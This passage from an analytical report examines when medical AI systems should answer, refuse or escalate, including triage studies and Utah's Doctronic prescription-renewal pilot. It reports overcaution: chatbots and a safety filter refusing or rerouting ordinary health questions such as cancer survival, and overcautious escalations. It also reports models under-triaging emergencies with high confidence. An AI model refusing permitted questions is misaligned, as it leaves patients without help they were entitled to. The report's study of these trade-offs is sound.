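Treating every case alike is much worse, costing 38,500 a day if the system answers everything and 35,400 if it escalates everything. Under full escalation, experts review the 700 clear cases at a cost of 14,000 and catch about two errors, which would have cost about 2,000 in total.

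The average loss from a refusal, r, can be 60 or 200 depending only on access to care. Suppose a refused person who finds a doctor elsewhere loses 40 in time and fees, and one who goes without treatment loses 440. Then r is 60 if 5% of refused people go without treatment, and 200 if 40% do. At 20%, r is 120, the point at which the best response to a very doubtful case switches from refusal to escalation. A designer therefore only needs to know whether r is above or below 120, and a few hundred follow-up calls to people the service has refused would probably show that.

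Access also determines how much the reviewers are worth. Without reviewers, the best policy at either refusal cost is to answer the clear and doubtful cases and refuse the very doubtful ones. This policy costs 19,500 a day when a refusal costs 60 and 33,500 a day when it costs 200. Review saves 2,000 a day at the lower refusal cost and 10,000 at the higher one.

The loss from an error matters as much. If a wrong output causes a loss of 10,000, as it might for methotrexate, the expected loss for even a clear case is 50 if the system answers and only 40 if it escalates. The service should then send the clear cases to reviewers, even though the system is 99.5% confident in them. It should refuse the other 300, because escalating them has an expected loss of 220 or 1,020 each, more than refusing them does in either version of the example.

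### How good review has to be

The 60% catch rate is the least certain number in the example. Each decision to escalate has a break-even catch rate, below which answering or refusing has a lower expected loss.

| Group | Alternative to escalation | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Answer | None (a perfect reviewer would still cost too much) |
| Doubtful | Answer | 0.40 |
| Very doubtful | Refuse, at a cost of 60 | 0.84 |
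| Very doubtful | Refuse, at a cost of 200 | 0.28 |

For the doubtful group, a review costs 20 and prevents d × 50 in losses, so it is worthwhile only if d exceeds 0.4. For the very doubtful group, the expected cost of review is c + (1 − d)pL, or 20 + 250(1 − d). When people can easily go elsewhere, refusing costs 60, so review must be excellent to be the better choice, with d above 0.84. When they can't, refusing costs 200, and even mediocre review is better as long as d exceeds 0.28.

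Poor review can be worse than no review. Suppose refusal costs 200 and the service escalates 300 cases a day because it believes its reviewers catch 60% of errors (d = 0.6), but they are rushed and catch only 20%. The daily cost is then 37,500 instead of the expected 23,500. The service could cut it to 33,500 by dismissing the reviewers and refusing the very doubtful cases. It would record 300 completed reviews a day at either catch rate, so it can detect the problem only by measuring the catch rate, for instance with seeded errors (known mistakes placed among real cases).

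Escalating a case from the doubtful group saves only 10, and other problems could remove that saving. If reviewers wrongly change 1% of the outputs that were right, the cost of escalation rises from 40 to 49.5, leaving a saving of 0.5. A wait in the queue that costs each patient 10 would by itself remove the whole saving.

### Arguments for refusing

People who prefer refusal worry most that human review will give false assurance. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), a proposal for checking the reasoning of language models, notes that automation bias can affect people who verify AI recommendations, and argues that a system with too little evidence should decline rather than give a person an uncertain conclusion to check. If reviewers catch 20% of errors, the other 80% reach patients with a clinician's approval, and a patient who might have questioned a chatbot is less likely to question a doctor.

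The best reply is that this is an objection to bad review, and that refusal also has hidden harms. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Health-ORSC-Bench* that people who meet repeated refusals may turn to less reliable sources. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens, and nobody can set r with much confidence until someone does.

Refusal is also quick. A person who is refused can phone a clinic within minutes, while a person in a queue for an expert may wait two days before being refused. But the speed helps only people who have a clinic to phone. A service can also limit the harm from waiting by telling patients when to expect an answer and letting them seek care elsewhere if it doesn't arrive by then.

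Escalation can also shift blame from the organization that deployed the system to the reviewer. A reviewer who approves a wrong output has their name on the decision, even if the organization allowed two minutes for it, whereas the organization is plainly responsible for the gap in service when the system refuses. But refusal can also let the organization escape blame, because the resulting harm may go unrecorded. A wrong prescription leaves a record that a lawyer can find, while a patient who stopped taking her tablets after a refusal may never appear in the company's data.

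Refusals also give the deployer a reason to improve the system, because they drive away customers. Cheap expert review, by contrast, can hide a system's weaknesses for years. But the easiest way to reduce refusals is to lower the standard for answering. And if the system refuses the hardest cases, its developer never learns the right answers to them.

### Arguments for review

The main argument for expert review is that it gives people a decision, which even a well-founded refusal does not. The argument fails if the reviewer approves every output, since the lisinopril patient would have got the same decision sooner and without taking up a reviewer's time if the system had answered.

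Experts can also have information that the system lacks. A clinician might remember that a patient had a blood test at another hospital, or hear on the phone that she is short of breath. Many review arrangements don't allow for this. A reviewer who has only the record the software used, and no time to call, can add general medical judgement but no new facts.

Reviewers' corrections can become training data for the cases where the system most needs it. However, the errors that reviewers miss enter the same data labelled as correct. In the example, 25 of the 100 very doubtful outputs are wrong. Reviewers correct 15 of these and approve the other 85 outputs, 10 of which are wrong. A system trained on those approvals will learn some of its own mistakes and may become more confident in them.

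Most of this dispute is about two numbers in the cost rule. People who favour refusal tend to assume a low catch rate, and people who favour review tend to assume a high cost of refusal. Both assumptions can be true of the same service. Blame and incentives are harder to fit into the rule because they affect how d and r change over time. For example, an employer that can pass the blame to its reviewers has less reason to give them enough time.

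### How chatbots handle emergencies

ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises people how soon to see a clinician. It has no escalation step, so no clinician checks the advice before the user reads it. A mistake can be an under-triage, where the advice is less urgent than the case requires, or an over-triage, where it is more urgent.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 case descriptions written for the study, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 emergency cases (52%), advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed an emergency department. It over-triaged 83 of 128 non-urgent cases (65%), mostly by advising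 an ordinary appointment, and sent none of them to an emergency department.

The 52% figure comes from only two conditions, each described with and without test results. One was a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. There were no misses in a further 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis.

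In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four emergency descriptions to six other models. The models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format, where they had to choose A, B, C or D. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions as a patient might and let the models reply in prose, the rate was 50%. It fell to 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten messages with a single letter. Every time the models under-triaged in prose, they advised the patient to be seen the same day, which was scored as one level too low. In a typical reply about ketoacidosis, the model told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or could not be checked.

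Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the headline rate comes from the test format. That seems right, and the clinician who audited a sample of the prose replies rated 20 of 23 as safe. But conditional advice adds a step to a referral, and it works only if a sick person carries it out. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes a study in which 53% of the patients that a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours, though some of them may not have needed to.

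The miss rate was lower for psychiatric emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%). Across all levels of urgency, 763 of the 786 wrong recommendations were too urgent. The cost rule supports some bias toward urgency. If a needless emergency visit costs 500 and a missed emergency costs 100,000, a chatbot should recommend emergency care for anyone whose chance of an emergency is above 0.5%.

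A confidence threshold would not have caught any of the 23 misses, because the chatbots' stated confidence was high in all of them, as it was in 95.6% of their ratings overall. The test was easier than real use in one way, since each message contained all the facts needed to judge the case.

Under-triage rates still vary a good deal among newer models. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. *Large language models for late-life depression* found under-triage rates of 10% for ChatGPT, 16% for Gemini and 22% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, across cases of all kinds. The studies use different cases and standards, so these rates can't be used to rank the products. They suggest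 that a designer should expect a model to miss at least a few of every hundred serious cases, and to show no sign of doubt in many of those.

Fixed triggers can fail too. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a description of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the description gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it added normal blood results, which had no bearing on the danger. A trigger for suicidal thoughts should depend only on the patient's words, and developers should test it by adding irrelevant details.

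### When chatbots refuse without need

Outright refusals of ordinary medical questions are rare. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages to four models. GPT-4o had the highest overall refusal rate, at 0.44%, with 2% in Zulu and zero in English. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test on 610 conversations about mental health, Claude Opus 5 refused 10, Claude Fable 5 refused 3, and the other 18 models refused none. Several of the Opus 5 refusals concerned psychiatric drugs or were replies to clinicians asking about patient care, where a refusal may do harm.

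Refusals are far more common when a harmless question resembles a dangerous one. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite harmful health requests as harmless ones, then collected about 1,000 that at least ten of 30 models had refused. On this set, GPT-5 refused 66.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 49.7% and Qwen-Max refused 0.1%. Because the researchers selected questions that models often refused, these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The spread between models is more informative because it shows that developers have made very different choices about the same questions.

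Safety filters can also withhold a model's answers to consumer health questions. When Anthropic first released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a filter sent requests that seemed to involve cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave Fable 5 500 common health searches. The filter rerouted 243 of them (49%), including 32 of the 36 about cancer, and cut off another 21 answers partway. One of the rerouted searches was "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 95 of the 500 (19%) but answered 218 of the 243 rerouted searches.

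Rerouting a request to an older model isn't the same as refusing it, and the study didn't record whether the older model then answered. An answer that stops partway is arguably worse, because the reader may see an alarming claim without the qualification that would have followed.

These refusals have little to do with uncertainty. Topics and wording that suggest misuse trigger the filters, so a question about surviving cancer can be refused even when the model could answer it correctly. Models also often answer when the evidence is unsound. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models medical questions with counterfactual treatments and evidence, some of them potentially hazardous, and an AI judge found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 outputs. A buyer who is told that a model "refuses when appropriate" should therefore ask whether the developer tested it on doubtful cases or only on dangerous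 requests.

Systems that withhold answers when they lack evidence answer fewer questions. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* tested six cancer-information chatbots on 62 questions each. Together, the chatbots gave no answer to 31% of the questions and gave answers containing false or unsupported statements to 19%. The share of questions answered ranged from 36% for the most cautious chatbot to 100%. Of the 116 non-answers, only 18 added anything useful, such as advice to contact a doctor or a cancer support centre. The other 98 were plain refusals, and one more sentence would have turned each into a referral.

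### Asking, informing and explaining the refusal

When the doubt comes from a missing fact, asking for it often costs less than answering, refusing or handing the case to an expert. Suppose that in the prescription example a question costs 10, 80% of people with very doubtful requests can supply the fact, and the chance of error in their cases then falls to 1%. The other 20% are refused or sent for review as before. The average cost of a very doubtful case falls from 60 to 30 if refusal costs 60, and from 120 to 42 if refusal costs 200.

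Among the prose replies that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected from chatbots, 60% made the advice depend on missing information, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. The rate of asking ranged from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. The study stopped after one reply, so it doesn't show whether the models would have used the answers well. Asking a question also takes time, which matters in an emergency. The better replies told the patient what to do if the missing information wasn't available.

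A system can also give general information but withhold the personal recommendation. *RESPECT* describes a chatbot that explains consent forms to people considering joining a medical study. It is meant to answer questions about the forms and recognize when a question needs a clinician's judgement, which its developers call "appropriate refusal". For the lisinopril patient, the system would explain why potassium matters and which symptoms need urgent care. That could prevent harm while she waits, but she still has no tablets, so the service should count the case as a refusal.

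General information may also reassure people too much. *Solidarity or Segregation?*, a commentary on ChatGPT Health, warns that people with little access to care may treat a fluent, sympathetic chatbot as a substitute for a professional. Refusal also harms these people most, which is a reason to review their cases first when review time is scarce.

An "informed refusal" also lists what the system would need to answer. In RAudit, several AI agents argue over a question while a separate model scores the quality of their reasoning. If the reasoning is good but the agents still disagree at the time limit, the system gives no answer. Instead, it reports which answers remain in dispute, what evidence is missing, and one "pivotal question" whose answer would settle the matter. For the lisinopril request, the report might list the agents' disagreement over whether renewal is safe, the lack of a recent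 potassium result, and the pivotal question of whether her potassium is now normal.

Chang and Geng tested how well the method exposes faulty reasoning, but they report no test of whether informed refusals help anyone. Related work does define a good refusal. In *CausalT5k*, a set of 5,147 cases about cause and effect, Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) require a model to name the flaw in a claim, ask for the missing information and decline to endorse the claim until it arrives. In one case, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience. The model has to ask whether anyone compared players of similar skill, and it earns no credit for saying only "more research is needed". *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) adds that a good reply can give conditional answers, one for each plausible value of the missing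 fact.

Two results in CausalT5k suggest how informed refusal could go wrong. In a set of 100 cases, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the invalid claims but accepted only 40% of the valid ones. In a separate set of 1,000 cases, five models identified the flaw 77% to 91% of the time, yet in about half of all cases they named the flaw and still got the final answer wrong. All of these models are now old, but the second result still matters for design because a system that lists the missing evidence and then recommends a dose anyway has not refused. The software around the model should enforce the refusal rather than rely on the model's wording.

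How useful an informed refusal is also depends on who receives it. In most places the patient can't order her own potassium test, so the list gives her little more than a reason to call a doctor. A clinician who receives the same list knows what to order. The list may therefore be most useful as a cover note on an escalated case, where it would speed up the review without giving the reviewer a conclusion to approve.

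### Who should set the threshold

The developer or the deploying company often sets the threshold, and neither bears all the costs. Suppose the company in the example pays for every error but loses only 2 in business when it refuses. Its cheapest policy is to refuse all 1,000 requests, including the 700 clear ones, which costs its users up to 200,000 a day. If it instead bears only a tenth of the loss from errors, pays 20 per review and loses 30 per refusal, it will answer everything, at a full cost of 38,500. In both cases the company applies the cost rule correctly but counts only its own costs.

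The Claude Fable 5 filter shows that the same problem can arise with good intentions. According to Adiniaev and colleagues, Anthropic said it had deliberately set the filter to catch some requests that were probably harmless, with a wider margin than at any earlier launch, in order to prevent serious misuse. It reported that the filter affected fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers all uses of the model and counts sessions rather than questions, so it doesn't contradict the 49% for health searches. But the average hid a heavy burden on people asking about cancer. A developer who sets one threshold for everyone should report its effects separately for the groups likely to bear them.

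A sensible division of the work gives each estimate to whoever knows most about it. The developer can estimate p and show that the estimates are calibrated. The deploying organization knows what a review costs and can measure its catch rate. Clinicians can judge the loss from an error, and the people who use the service know best what happens to them after a refusal. Somebody accountable for both errors and refusals, such as a hospital's safety committee or a regulator, should then approve the threshold, because a committee accountable only for errors will tend to set it too low, and one accountable only for waiting times will tend to set it too high.

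Committees will find it hard to name costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) observes that the necessary cost information is usually missing in practice. It is easier to ask a committee how many people the service should turn away to prevent one wrong prescription. An answer of about 17 matches the example's refusal cost of 60 and error loss of 1,000, which give a threshold of 6% where no review is available. The committee can also read the trade-off from the system's own results. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that, under Chow's rule, the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the threshold. At 6%, another 100 refusals would prevent about six errors, and the committee can discuss whether that is worth it.

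If the members still can't agree, they can set the coverage, which is the share of cases the system answers, instead of the threshold. Some methods limit refusals separately for positive and negative cases, so a hospital could allow the system to withhold results from many healthy patients but from very few sick ones. But if a hospital lets the system refuse at most 5% of cases, and 10% of one day's patients are unlike any the system has seen, the system will still answer at least half of them.

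## A system in use: AI prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system legally participate in renewing prescriptions, a decision that state law otherwise reserves for licensed clinicians. The system belongs to Doctronic, which offers health advice by chatbot and video visits with doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026), in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, said it wanted to learn whether faster renewals would stop people with chronic conditions from running out of medicine. Unusually, the public can read both the pilot's escalation rules and a summary of the reviewing physicians' decisions.

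### What happens to a request

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. For 12 months, the state won't enforce certain licensing laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows its safety plan. The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192. The list includes lisinopril, common antidepressants and contraceptives, and blood thinners such as apixaban, but not methotrexate. The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, which is a drug the law restricts because people may abuse it.

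A patient first proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records. It then asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent blood tests, and applies clinical guidelines to the answers. The system recommends a renewal if one seems appropriate; otherwise, the case goes to a Doctronic physician.

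Several fixed triggers also send a case to a physician, such as a more recent prescription with a different dose, conflicting answers, or signs that the drug is causing complications. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician. The system should also escalate when a case's complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement doesn't define those thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how the system measures uncertainty.

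Some patients get a refusal instead. If the system can't confirm who the patient is or read the label, it tells her it can't help and gives her an email address for technical support. A patient who has thrown away the bottle may still be a safe candidate for renewal. A physician on a video call could probably resolve the problem in a few minutes, but the system doesn't refer the patient to one unless she asks.

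The woman with nine lisinopril tablets left could use this service. If she says her last blood test was two years ago, the system should escalate her request, because needing new lab work was one of the pilot's reasons for escalation. But if she wrongly remembers a recent test, her pharmacy records won't show the mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that Surescripts doesn't reliably include lab results, blood pressure readings or new diagnoses.

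### Three phases of review

Physicians check fewer of the system's renewals, and check them later, as the pilot advances. These are the terms as signed:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review of recommended renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | All, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | All, after the system has issued the prescription |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% each month, after issue |

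Published accounts differ on whether the first 250 are renewals or patients. Medical Economics (2026) reported 250 renewals in each drug class. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford summary of an article by the health policy scholar Michelle Mello, reported 250 patients. The signed agreement specifies 250 patients in total, whatever drugs they take.

The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to Phase 2 separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. If the groups are the nine classes in the original drug list, physicians will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance.

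This is an improvement. Under the original rule, most of the 250 patients could have been taking statins and allergy tablets, and the system could have started renewing blood thinners on its own after physicians had checked only a handful of those renewals. But 250 cases are too few to rule out rare errors. If physicians found no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

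Review in Phase 2 comes too late to stop a wrong prescription, but it can still prevent harm from drugs that do damage slowly. If a physician reads the lisinopril case two days after the renewal, there is time to call the patient and order a blood test, but two days may be too long for a patient who is bleeding internally on apixaban.

In Phase 3, physicians will see at most 10% of the renewals that the system issues. The monthly sample is a way to measure the error rate, but it will protect few individual patients, and it may not measure the rate very well. Suppose the system issues 1,000 renewals in a month, 2% of them are wrong, and physicians review 50 (5%). On average, they would find one error, but there is a 36% chance that they would find none.

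### The first results

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026, when physicians were still checking every renewal. As TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the other 9%. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

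| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 (would have held the renewal) | 720 |
| AI escalated | 193 | 87 (found the escalation overcautious) | 280 |
| All requests | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

The AI sorted requests clearly better than chance. Physicians thought 69% of the cases it escalated needed a closer look, compared with 9% of the renewals it recommended. But they thought 258 of the 1,000 requests needed a closer look, and the AI escalated only 193 of those, about three-quarters, and recommended renewing the other 65.

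The 65 held renewals matter most for safety, because in Phase 3 nearly all of them would go straight to the pharmacy. The physicians wanted facts that the AI hadn't collected, and many of the patients' test results would presumably have been normal, so the holds don't prove that the AI made 65 errors. Some of these cases might not need a physician if the AI first asked the patient for a recent result.

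The 87 overcautious escalations delay patients and take up physicians' time. The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. If it does so by raising the threshold, some of the 193 appropriate escalations will also become automatic renewals, but the published figures don't show how many.

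### What the 97% figure means

When the first physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. The state also reported a more favorable figure of 97%, the share of cases in which at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare. That leaves about 22 of the 720 recommended renewals that both physicians would have held. The second physician agreed with the AI's recommendation in the other 43 of the 65 cases that got a second review.

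This second review shows that many of the holds were matters of judgement on which doctors differ. But the second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, not the 655 renewals that the first had approved, so the figure could only go up. If a second physician had held 5% of those 655, both doctors would have approved 86% of the recommended renewals. Even if the second physician had held none of them, the share would have been only 91%.

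The choice between the two figures could decide whether the pilot moves forward. In the previous section's invented example, review was worthwhile when the chance of error was above 3.3%. If the first physicians were right, 9% of the AI's recommended renewals were premature, and physicians should keep checking all of them. If only the 22 count, the rate is 3%, and the system could act alone. A premature renewal usually does less harm than the wrong output in that example, so 3.3% is probably too strict, but the choice of figure would still decide the outcome for any threshold between 3% and 9%.

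In some of Utah's newer pilots, AI systems start new treatments, and physicians must agree with the AI at least 95% of the time before a pilot can move to lighter review. Doctronic would fail that test with 91% and pass it with 97%. Its contract with the state lists the agreement rate as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Before approving Phase 2, the state should set a minimum and specify how to count disputed cases. Using the first physician's verdict is the better method because it treats every renewal the same way.

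Utah officials told the state's Medical Licensing Board, in a presentation titled *Healthcare AI*, that physician reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring about the AI's judgement, given the information it has, but it is little evidence that the information was sufficient, because the physicians worked from what the AI had gathered. For example, two doctors who both lack a potassium result can agree and both be wrong.

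### Limits of the data

Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare reports how many requests these percentages are based on, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 requests, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points for the 91% and about 11 for the 69%. The percentages also seem to exclude anyone the system turned away at the identity or label check, since the renewals and escalations add to 100%.

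The physicians who judged the AI's performance work for Doctronic. They may well be conscientious, but the company needs good results to advance. The state published their verdicts before anyone outside the company had checked them. The office has since started an independent review.

The physicians may also have seen the AI's recommendation before forming their own opinion. The agreement describes them as reviewing the AI's decisions and doesn't require them to judge a case before seeing its decision. If they saw the recommendation first, automation bias may have inflated the 91%. They were at least willing to overrule the AI when it escalated a case, but a company that hopes to automate more also benefits when escalations are judged overcautious.

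There are no results yet on patient outcomes. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. But the absence of reported incidents is very weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone, because Doctronic's physicians were still checking every renewal, and people might not connect a patient's kidney damage with a renewal from months earlier. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most outcome measures for later phases.

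The results also lack a comparison with ordinary care. Independent physicians could review AI renewals and renewals from Utah clinics without knowing which was which. If they held 9% of each, the AI would be no worse than the system it replaces.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every renewal requires a new clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

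State officials refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that a physician still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and says that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It also invites the board to examine the data and help assess future pilots.

The reply is a good answer for Phase 1, provided that the physicians' review is substantive, but it doesn't address the board's main worry, which is about renewals that no physician has considered. The board compared the AI with careful practice, and ordinary practice is often less careful. In its memorandum of 6 May, the office noted that clinicians in many practices approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that a Utah pharmacist can already supply 30 days of most current medicines in an emergency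 without a prescriber's approval. But the office also conceded that missing information matters most in the care of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

The office considered requiring access to the patient's medical record for renewal, with a free video visit as the alternative. It decided against this because many of the people the pilot is meant to help have no regular doctor and so may have no record to retrieve. (By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.) Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book the free visit, and record the reason when they decline both. In terms of the cost rule, the office judged that turning these patients away would do more harm than a few renewals made with less information. That may be right, but the pilot has not yet measured either harm.

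The office also proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before every renewal, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. They would also need current lab results on file and a physician visit at about 90 days. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, Doctronic would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first renewal. These fixed triggers are well chosen, but they are hard to reconcile with the office's claim in the same memorandum that the list already excludes drugs that need routine lab monitoring. The office proposed no such rule for lisinopril, which also calls for periodic blood tests. The state did remove two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

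Responsibility for mistakes was another weak point. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, which the office presents as a guarantee that someone is accountable. An injured patient can still sue, but under the agreement the state will not discipline a physician who relies on the AI and is involved only as the named prescriber.

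Other groups shared the board's doubts. The consumer organization Public Citizen backed the call for suspension in May. In June the American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety. Most prescribers in LaRocco and colleagues' survey didn't support autonomous renewals either. Mello thought the pilot deserved analysis rather than outright dismissal. But she also noted, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, that people knew little about the system's performance and that the state had no plan at that point for an independent evaluation.

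### The programme in late 2026

ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic was still in Phase 1 in July 2026 and expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The pilot's first term ran out in October. The office must decide whether to extend the pilot, according to its published answers, which do not announce an extension.

Utah has approved more pilots. Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions, and August AI also handles renewals. Nolla Health can diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, and Expect Fitness provides assessments and physical therapy exercises. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The state has also asked the Medical Licensing Board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

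The rules for pilots that start new treatments are stricter than Doctronic's original terms. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription, and the AI must catch every case that its rules bar it from handling. In the final stage, physicians review at least 10% of cases each month. A severe injury to a patient would return the whole pilot to full physician review. These rules require far more physician time, and if all 40 proposals went ahead, Utah would need many doctors willing to check the AIs' work.

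## Staffing the review queue

If Utah's pilots multiply, somebody will have to work out how many physicians the reviews require. The answer will be higher than the number of daily cases divided by the number one physician can handle in a day, because cases arrive unevenly and a queue forms well before every reviewer is busy all day.

The cost rule charged a fixed 20 for each review. That covers the reviewer's time, but not the delay each escalated case causes for the cases behind it. The cost of that delay is trivial when reviewers have spare time, but can exceed the cost of the review itself when they don't.

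### What one more case costs

In the prescription example, the service escalates 300 of its 1,000 daily requests when refusal has serious consequences. Over an eight-hour day, that is 37.5 cases an hour. If a review takes 12 minutes on average, one reviewer can clear five cases an hour and eight can clear 40, which looks like enough.

Suppose that requests arrive at random and that review times are exponential, meaning many short reviews and a few long ones. The mean wait before a review starts is then

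W = P / (nμ − λ)

where λ is the number of cases arriving per hour, n is the number of reviewers, μ is the number each clears per hour, and P is the chance that a new case finds every reviewer busy. With eight reviewers, P is 0.81 and the wait is 0.81/2.5 hours, or about 19 minutes. With ten, P is 0.31 and the wait is 0.31/12.5 hours, or about 1.5 minutes.

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Mean wait | Total waiting added by one more case | Working days to recover from one day of 600 cases |
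|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94% | 19 minutes | 6.3 hours | 14 |
| 9 | 83% | 4 minutes | 41 minutes | 4 |
| 10 | 75% | 1.5 minutes | 13 minutes | 2 |

An extra case delays everyone behind it until a reviewer is next free with nobody waiting. With ten reviewers that happens soon. With eight it can take most of a day, and the small delays to each patient add up to more than six hours. (These are long-run averages for a queue that carries over from day to day. A team that starts each morning with nothing waiting would do better.)

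Suppose an hour of waiting costs a patient 2. With eight reviewers, one more escalation then costs 20 for the review and about 12.5 in waiting. Before waiting is counted, escalating a doubtful case saves only 10 compared with answering it, so the waiting cost outweighs the saving. Escalation is now worthwhile only above a 5.4% chance of error, up from 3.3%, and the doubtful group has a 5% chance. But the service shouldn't stop escalating that group. If it escalates four fewer cases a day, the waiting cost of one more falls to about 8.6, which is less than the saving of 10, so the rest are worth escalating.

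Hiring is the other way to shorten the wait. At the example's rates, two more reviewers cost 1,600 a day and save patients about 90 hours of waiting. Hiring them is justified if avoiding an hour's wait is worth more than about 18 to a patient, which is unlikely for a routine renewal but certain for a suspected stroke.

The stronger argument for spare capacity is that demand changes. If escalations rise by 10% to 330 cases a day, eight reviewers can clear only 320, so the backlog grows by ten cases a day and reaches about 200 after a month of working days. This happens without any mistake by the reviewers, who are on average only slightly busier than before.

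If escalations double to 600 in a day, eight reviewers can give each case only 6.4 minutes. If they keep to 12 minutes per case, they will leave 280 cases for the next day. They normally have time for only 20 extra cases a day, so they will need 14 working days to catch up. A doubling is plausible, since in the liver study a threshold set on scans from one source would have sent reviewers nearly twice as many scans from another source as planned.

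### Thresholds that follow the queue

Three papers from 2026 model what a system should do about this. They offer mathematics and simulations, not results from working review teams.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, let the threshold depend on two things, the number of cases in the queue and the current reliability of the system. For each new case, the system compares two costs and escalates if

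expected loss from answering ≥ cost of a review + V(q + 1) − V(q)

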